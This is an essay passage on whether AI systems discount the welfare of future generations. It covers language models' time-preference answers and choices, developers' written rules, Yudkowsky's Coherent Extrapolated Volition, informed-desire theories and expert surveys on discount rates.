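Changing the name on a sweatshirt shifted the share of future-focused answers by 34 percentage points. *Story Imprinting* interprets this as the model adopting the beliefs of characters who resemble it, and the assistant apparently resembles people from elite universities. A smaller effect also appeared in Kimi-K2.6.

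The last row matters more for predicting behaviour. The random stories favoured each side equally often. Training on them barely changed how often GPT-4.1 defended the future in its open answers, but it raised the probability that the model would recommend the future-focused charity from 16% to 69%. After this training the model nearly always took a side, so it argued for the present about seven times in ten while usually recommending that charity. Its stated view poorly predicted even its choices on another short questionnaire.

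### Developers' written rules

Developers can also tell a model whose interests to consider. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should act on, such as users and businesses that build products with it, from others whose interests it should still weigh. Under the constitution, Claude should also consider the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally, which could include animals and digital minds. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and is meant to prevent serious harm to users or anyone else.

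Both documents' protections for others can cover people who aren't born yet, but neither document sets a rate for discounting later harms. So if a customer makes a lawful request that would harm people in 200 years, the weight the model gives that harm depends on the same unstable tendencies that the questionnaires reveal.

### Whether patient answers predict patient actions

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a harder test than the questionnaire. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts also set a deadline for the choice to produce results. If the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time.

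Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always chose the $20,000 in these cases. The version of Qwen3-4B whose internals the researchers had studied chose the useless ten-year option about half the time, and nearly always picked whichever option was listed first. Some of the Claude models seemed to succeed by choosing the earlier sum for any date less than ten years away, a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

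When the prompt gave no date, the order of the options still strongly affected some models' choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year sum 62% of the time overall, but the rate was 100% when that sum came second and 23% when it came first, so the overall figure is weak evidence of patience. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year sum more than 90% of the time in either order, so its patience on this question appears genuine.

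The questionnaire score also fails to predict these choices. At Qwen3-4B's $k$ of 0.0025, $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900 today and $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700, so the model should choose the earlier sum. But all three versions of the model chose the ten-year option at least 96% of the time when no date was set, and the size of the later sum made almost no difference. The formula may not hold so far beyond the six months that the questionnaire covers, which is a reason not to use it for decisions about the next century.

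A model's patient answer is therefore weak evidence of how it will act as an agent. The evidence is somewhat better if the model gives the same answer when the order, wording and amounts change, as the strongest models did in part of this test. Even then, a questionnaire leaves out the pressure an agent is under to finish a task and follow instructions. The agent's training may also have rewarded quick results that users liked.

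A more informative experiment would give an agent a long task and a limited budget, and let it spend part of the budget on preventing a harm that would occur after the task ends. The people at risk would never give the agent any feedback. If the agent spent less to prevent a harm in 2150 than to prevent an equally certain harm to the same number of people next year, it would be discounting future people in practice, regardless of its answers about $1,000.

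## Whether reflection would remove the preference for the present

Designers could aim an AI at extrapolated preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected longer, rather than at the choices people make today. If living people would then stop favouring the present, an AI that served only them might still treat future beings fairly, but otherwise it would favour the present too.

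### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI. It begins with a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

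An AI built on this plan would work out what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer learning from one another. It would act where the resulting wishes agreed. Agreement would depend on how strong and settled the wishes were as well as how many people held them, so a strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.

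Some extrapolations of a person's wishes are safer than others. Someone who chooses to save 100 people now instead of 200 later, only because they wrongly expect medicine to save the 200, would change their mind as soon as they learned the truth. Yudkowsky calls this a short distance. A change that takes years of education and argument is a medium distance, and at a long distance the present person couldn't understand the result. He uses "spread" for unpredictability in the outcome. If a person's view of future lives depended on which argument they heard first, an AI extrapolating their wishes should leave the options open and not guess.

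In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discusses the proposal as an example of indirect normativity, in which designers give an AI a way of finding out what to value instead of a list of values. He compares it with telling an AI to do whatever is morally right. The two instructions could lead an AI to treat the future differently. If temporal neutrality is true, an AI told to do what is right would give later welfare full weight, even if every living person would still discount it after reflecting. But if there are no such moral truths, that AI would have none to follow, while people's extrapolated wishes would still exist.

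### Fully informed desires

Philosophers asked what people would want with full information long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of a person would want for their actual self. In his example, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, but his informed self would want him to drink clear fluids, which would make him better.

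Brandt asked people to picture facts vividly because they can know a fact without being moved by it. Coleman and DeSteno's readers felt more for a future victim after picturing her for only half a minute, but nobody could do this for everyone affected by a policy. Spending half a minute on each of the eight billion people now alive would take about 7,600 years. Somebody therefore has to choose which lives the reflecting person pictures, and choosing mostly present or mostly future people could decide in advance whether the preference for the present survives.

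David Sobel (1994) raised the more general difficulty that some ways of life can be fully understood only by people who live them, perhaps without knowing the alternatives. A single mind may therefore be unable to hold all the experiences it would need to compare. Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that the informed self's verdict would have any authority. A person who had absorbed so much might have become somebody else, and it isn't obvious why sharing a past with that person would be a reason to defer to them. Yudkowsky's measure of distance partly answers this worry, because he trusts a result less the harder it would be to explain to the person it is supposed to represent.

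Brandt's and Railton's accounts are also hard to apply to future generations, because they work best for a person's own life, where regret provides a check. A man who saves too little for his old age will probably wish he had saved more. He will never regret neglecting the people of 2300 in that way, because he will die long before he could see what happened to them.

### Why people discount, and what reflection would change

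Ramsey blamed discounting on weak imagination, and the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou blamed it on a faulty "telescopic faculty". On their account, later welfare looks small only because it is far off, and a person who saw it clearly would give it full weight.

Pigou's writing suggests that reflection might not be enough to remove the preference for the present. Beard and Kaczmarek quote his view that the state should protect the future against both people's irrational discounting and their preference for themselves over their descendants. Better information could correct the irrational discounting, but a person can understand their descendants' interests clearly and still put themselves first.

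Ramsey's private view was also more complicated than his published one. In the talk where he said the end of the world had almost no present value at compound interest, he described his picture of the world as drawn in perspective, with people filling the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits. He applied the same perspective to time. An artist who draws a star that small knows how big it is, and Ramsey seems to have been content with his outlook, which is closer to partiality than to an error.

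If partiality explains the discount, part of it should survive reflection. Mogensen has reflected at length and still thinks it is permissible for living people collectively to favour nearer generations, within limits. But some people may want welfare to come sooner for no further reason. Such a preference doesn't depend on any belief that information could correct, so all of it would survive.

Suppose somebody now discounts the welfare of strangers by 1% a year. The table shows the weight they would give a future stranger relative to a living one after full reflection, depending on what caused the discount.

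| Source of the discount | Weight in 100 years | Weight in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Weak imagination | 1 | 1 |
| Partiality to one's own family, wrongly applied to strangers | 1 | 1 |
| Partiality of living people to nearer generations, with Mogensen's floor of 1/500 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| A basic preference for earlier welfare | 0.37 | 0.00005 |

Most people's discounting probably has several sources, of which a basic preference for the present is the hardest to detect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build their preferences from reasons and values rather than starting from bare wants. Answers in the Maryland survey fit this view, since respondents could give reasons for their choices. But people can invent reasons for something they would want anyway, so a better test is to remove the reason and see whether the preference remains. Law and colleagues did this by stating the chances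 of rescue, and people who were willing to trade still discounted slightly. Doubt about the forecast could explain some of that discounting, but the result also leaves out people who refused to trade, among whom a basic preference might be strongest.

### What consistency can rule out

Clear thinking alone can counter present bias, one form of the discount, by exposing a contradiction in it. Someone who plans to start giving to a long-term fund next January, but every January wants to put it off for another year, fails by her own standards. If she understood the pattern, she would have reason to commit herself in advance or to distrust the impulse to delay.

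A constant rate of pure time preference has no such flaw. Seen from today, welfare in year 101 has a fixed weight relative to welfare in year 100, and a year from now the ratio will be the same:

$$\frac{e^{-101\delta}}{e^{-100\delta}} = \frac{e^{-100\delta}}{e^{-99\delta}} = e^{-\delta}$$

This holds whether $\delta$ is 0.1% or 10%. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, requires only this sort of consistency among preferences. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, it doesn't address which preferences are acceptable.

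Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Monday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much, and his preferences are perfectly consistent, yet most people would say that something is wrong with them. If they are right, it's because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. The objection to pure time preference has the same form, so it depends on a judgement about what counts as a reason, which consistency alone can't supply.

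Consistency does put pressure on a person who holds other views as well. Many people would agree that one life today should never outweigh a billion lives at any time in the next 10,000 years. A constant rate is compatible with this only if

$$\delta \le \frac{\ln(10^9)}{10{,}000} \approx 0.21\% \text{ a year}$$

Anybody who discounts at 1% and accepts the judgement about a billion lives must cut the rate to 0.2%, abandon the judgement, or let the rate fall with distance in time. A falling rate brings back the risk that people will reverse their plans. Most people would probably give up the 1% rate before the judgement, though logic doesn't require it.

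### What economists and philosophers recommend

Nobody has run Yudkowsky's procedure, but some economists have thought about discounting for years. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed economists who had written about it in *Discounting Disentangled* (2015; final journal version 2018). They searched 103 leading journals for articles on discounting since 2000 and found 627 potential experts. They asked what pure time preference an international organisation should use for projects with effects more than a century away.

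The 180 economists who answered that question gave a mean of 1.10% a year and a median of 0.50%. The most common answer was zero, and the highest was 8%. Of the 180, 38% recommended between 0% and 0.1%. Drupp and colleagues therefore rejected a claim by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that there was a broad consensus for zero or nearly zero.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers who had published on the subject. Their median answer was 0.075%, well below the economists', though a few gave much higher figures. The table shows how much weight each answer gives later welfare.

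| Recommended pure time preference | Rate per year | Weight in 100 years | Weight in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, most common answer | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Philosophers, median | 0.075% | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Economists, median | 0.50% | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Economists, mean | 1.10% | 0.33 | 0.00002 |

Nesje and colleagues identified 46 philosophers with relevant expertise. Of these, 29 replied, 15 were willing to answer any of the questions with numbers, and only 14 gave a rate of pure time preference. The difference between the professions is statistically significant (p = 0.043), but one or two different answers could have changed that. Many of the philosophers disliked the whole approach of adding up discounted welfare, so their silence can't be counted as support for zero or any other rate.

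The economists' figures are also hard to read as reflective preferences. They were advising an organisation, and some thought it should follow the public's preferences. One respondent wanted "some deference to individuals' own preference parameters". Someone who defers in this way could recommend a positive rate while personally caring about all generations equally. Another respondent suggested about 0.2% to allow for catastrophes, which isn't pure time preference.

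The economists' answers about pure time preference also had little influence on what they recommended to governments. Under the Ramsey rule, raising pure time preference by one percentage point raises the discount rate by one point. Economists whose figure for pure time preference was a point higher recommended a social discount rate only about a third of a point higher. Only 36 of them recommended the rate that the Ramsey rule gives from their own inputs. Most of them evidently treated pure time preference as one consideration among several.

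The gap between philosophers and economists made almost no difference in climate policy. When Nesje and colleagues put each group's median answers into an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model, the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 was $219 with the philosophers' answers and $227 with the economists'. The philosophers' higher median for $\eta$ offset their lower pure time preference. That offset depends on later people being richer, so it wouldn't apply to decisions about whether later people exist or whether they die young.

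### Reflection or selection

If experts discount the future less than other people, they may have changed their minds through reflection, or people who already cared about the future may have been more likely to become experts. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Selection probably doesn't fully explain why so many of the economists surveyed favour a rate of almost zero. If 10% of all economists favour such a rate, they would have to be more than five times as likely as their colleagues to publish on discounting for selection alone to raise the share among experts to 38%. That seems a lot, because the survey included co-authors who weren't specialists, and many people write about discount rates for technical reasons that have nothing to do with justice between generations. The 10% is a guess, however, and with 20% the factor would be about two and a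 half.

Selection bias is a more serious worry with the philosophers. Someone who thinks that dates obviously don't matter has more reason to write a paper attacking economists' discounting than someone who finds it unobjectionable has to defend it. Philosophers also read one another, and most of that work rejects pure time preference, so their agreement may partly reflect what their teachers assigned. Economists learn instead to take preferences as given.

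The surveys show that long reflection doesn't lead everyone to the same view. One philosopher told Nesje and colleagues that time has no moral significance in itself. Another mostly accepted Cowen and Parfit's arguments against discounting, but thought it acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to those "nearer and dearer to us". Both presumably knew the same arguments. If an AI extrapolated these two people's views, it's quite possible that they would still disagree.

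To find out what reflection does, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. They could randomly assign students to a course that gave the best arguments on both sides, and ask for their views on future lives before the course, just after it and a year later. The nearest existing evidence is the study in which Americans read and wrote about their links to later generations and then reported more concern for them. But those participants were given only one side and answered immediately. Future Design, in which players take on the role of a future person, has the same limitation as evidence of what people would conclude for themselves.

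### Whether an evolutionary origin discredits the preference

A person who reflected would also learn where the preference came from. Kazeev and Phan, who trace human values to the demands of survival in small groups, argue that even consistent preferences can lead a large technological society into serious trouble. Applied to discounting, the argument is that natural selection would have made people impatient whether or not later welfare matters less, so their impatience is not evidence that it does.

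Pointing out that the preference for the present has an evolutionary origin is a good reply to someone who defends discounting by saying that it seems right. It is a much weaker reply to someone who claims only to want earlier welfare more, because a want doesn't have to be evidence of anything. Parents' love for their children also has an evolutionary origin, and parents who learn this don't love their children less or think that they should.

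Sympathy for strangers evolved just as impatience did, so if an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit an attitude, temporal neutrality would also lose much of its appeal. Its defenders can answer that they rely on an argument rather than a feeling, but that argument would be just as strong if nobody knew anything about evolution.

It isn't clear that evolution explains pure time preference toward future generations. The models by Rogers and by Robson and his co-authors predict impatience about resources, which is different from caring less about a stranger because she will live in 2200.

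The history of a preference can show that it has outlived its purpose. A person who realised that their impatience was adapted to famine and early death, as Robson and Samuelson's model suggests, might treat it as most of us treat a taste for sugar. Knowing why sugar tastes good doesn't make it taste worse, but it helps people decide that they would like to want it less. Yudkowsky's procedure gives weight to such wishes because it is based on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. There is some sign of a similar wish about the future in Coleman and DeSteno's study, whose readers felt less for a later victim yet agreed more strongly that later lives should count equally. It is unknown how many people would keep that view if they had to give something up for it.

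### Whose wishes, and how far to extrapolate them

Reflection can't correct a bias built into the procedure for reflecting. Yudkowsky would begin with the people alive when the AI starts. He cares a great deal about later people and writes of a future with trillions of lives or more. But he thinks some key decisions rightly belong to the living, who would become the minds that rethink them. This first group would decide whether to include anyone else, such as chimpanzees.

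He expects the wishes of living people to converge partly because goodwill adds up while hostility cancels out. One nation's wish to harm another is offset by the other's equal wish to harm it, but the wishes of people who love everyone reinforce one another. Favouritism between living families also cancels out, since each family favours different children. A preference for the living over the unborn doesn't cancel out, because everyone consulted is on the same side of it and the people who would oppose it have not been born.

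The answer also depends on how far the extrapolation goes. If people only correct their factual mistakes, they keep whatever discount doesn't depend on those mistakes. If they also hear the arguments, the expert surveys suggest that many would accept a rate near zero while others would not. Nobody can say what they would prefer if the extrapolation went further. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game ends. Learning changed what people cared about as well as how they pursued it, and the hunter-gatherer might not recognise the scientist's wishes as a better-informed version of his own.

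Reflection also leaves open the date from which a person discounts. Yudkowsky suggests imagining what a person would think after growing up for another fifty years. Suppose a woman in 2026 would, after those fifty years, still discount welfare by 1% for each year from the present. She would give welfare in 2126 a weight of 0.61 if she counted from 2076, but 0.37 if she counted from 2026. Her preference for "sooner" doesn't settle which weight is her considered view, so the AI has to decide.

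### Whether concern for others would be enough

Living people's concern for strangers might protect the future even if each of them cared very little. Suppose that there are $N$ living people, that each gives their own welfare a weight of 1 and every stranger's a weight of $c$, and that the AI adds these weights up. A future person then gets $cN$ in total, while a living person gets $1 + c(N-1)$, because they also count themselves. The ratio is

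$$\frac{cN}{1 + c(N-1)}$$

Suppose each of eight billion people cares about any stranger, living or future, a millionth as much as about themselves. Their total concern for a future person is then 0.9999 times their total concern for a living person. At a billionth, the ratio is still 0.89. Selfishness has little effect on the total because each living person gets extra weight only from themselves, while billions of others care slightly about everyone. If people cared somewhat less about future strangers than about living ones, the ratio would fall by about the same proportion. Reflection would therefore only have to make people care equally about future and living strangers, even if they still cared far more about themselves.

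This result assumes that people care about each future person separately, and they may not. In the experiments by Law and colleagues, multiplying the number of people saved by ten hardly changed participants' choices. Suppose each living person's concern for the whole future is worth 1% of their concern for themselves, however many people that future contains. If it contains a trillion people, the combined concern of everyone alive today comes to 0.00008 for each of them, compared with at least 1 for each living person. Whether reflection would make people respond to numbers therefore matters far more than whether it would make them kinder. Better reasoning might well make them respond to numbers, since few people would defend ignoring the difference between ten deaths and a hundred once somebody pointed it out.

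The method of combining people's wishes can also undo the protection. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only a fifth of people would care about fairness after extrapolation. The rest might pass a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, because this would harm nobody who had a vote. The fifth who objected could win if the AI added up strengths of feeling, but they would lose if it counted each person equally. He calls this outcome a real possibility. His main safeguard is a "Last Judge", also a living person, who would look at the result and could only approve it or switch the AI off.

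Yudkowsky doubts that extrapolating a six-month-old's own mind would produce anything a parent would recognise as growing up, so infants would depend on what adults want for them. That seems safe enough, because nearly all adults want infants to do well. A stranger born in 2300 or a digital mind would also depend on what adults want, but could not count on nearly as much affection.

Including future beings directly would be difficult because they have no minds for an AI to study yet, and because who comes into existence depends on what the AI does. An AI that served everybody who would ever live could change its own instructions by creating many people who agreed with each other. Its designers could instead name living trustees for the future or write in a few protections, but Yudkowsky objects to this. He says that if he listed ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong, and he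 doesn't think programmers should settle such questions for humanity.

His own argument for caution nevertheless supports some protection for future generations. He prefers to start from humanity's collective wishes because people could later switch to following individual wishes, whereas starting from individual wishes would be permanent. By the same reasoning, an AI that at first refuses to risk human extinction or use up what later people need can relax that rule if reflection shows it is mistaken, but an AI that starts without the rule may cause extinction and leave nobody to correct it.

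Yudkowsky's essay also contains a milder version of this, in which blocking an action takes much less agreement than carrying one out. He later treated it as an optional feature, worried that it would make bad starting rules too hard to change. This version would serve future generations well because it could work even if most people kept their preference for the present, as long as enough people, after thinking it over, would object strongly to an irreversible loss.
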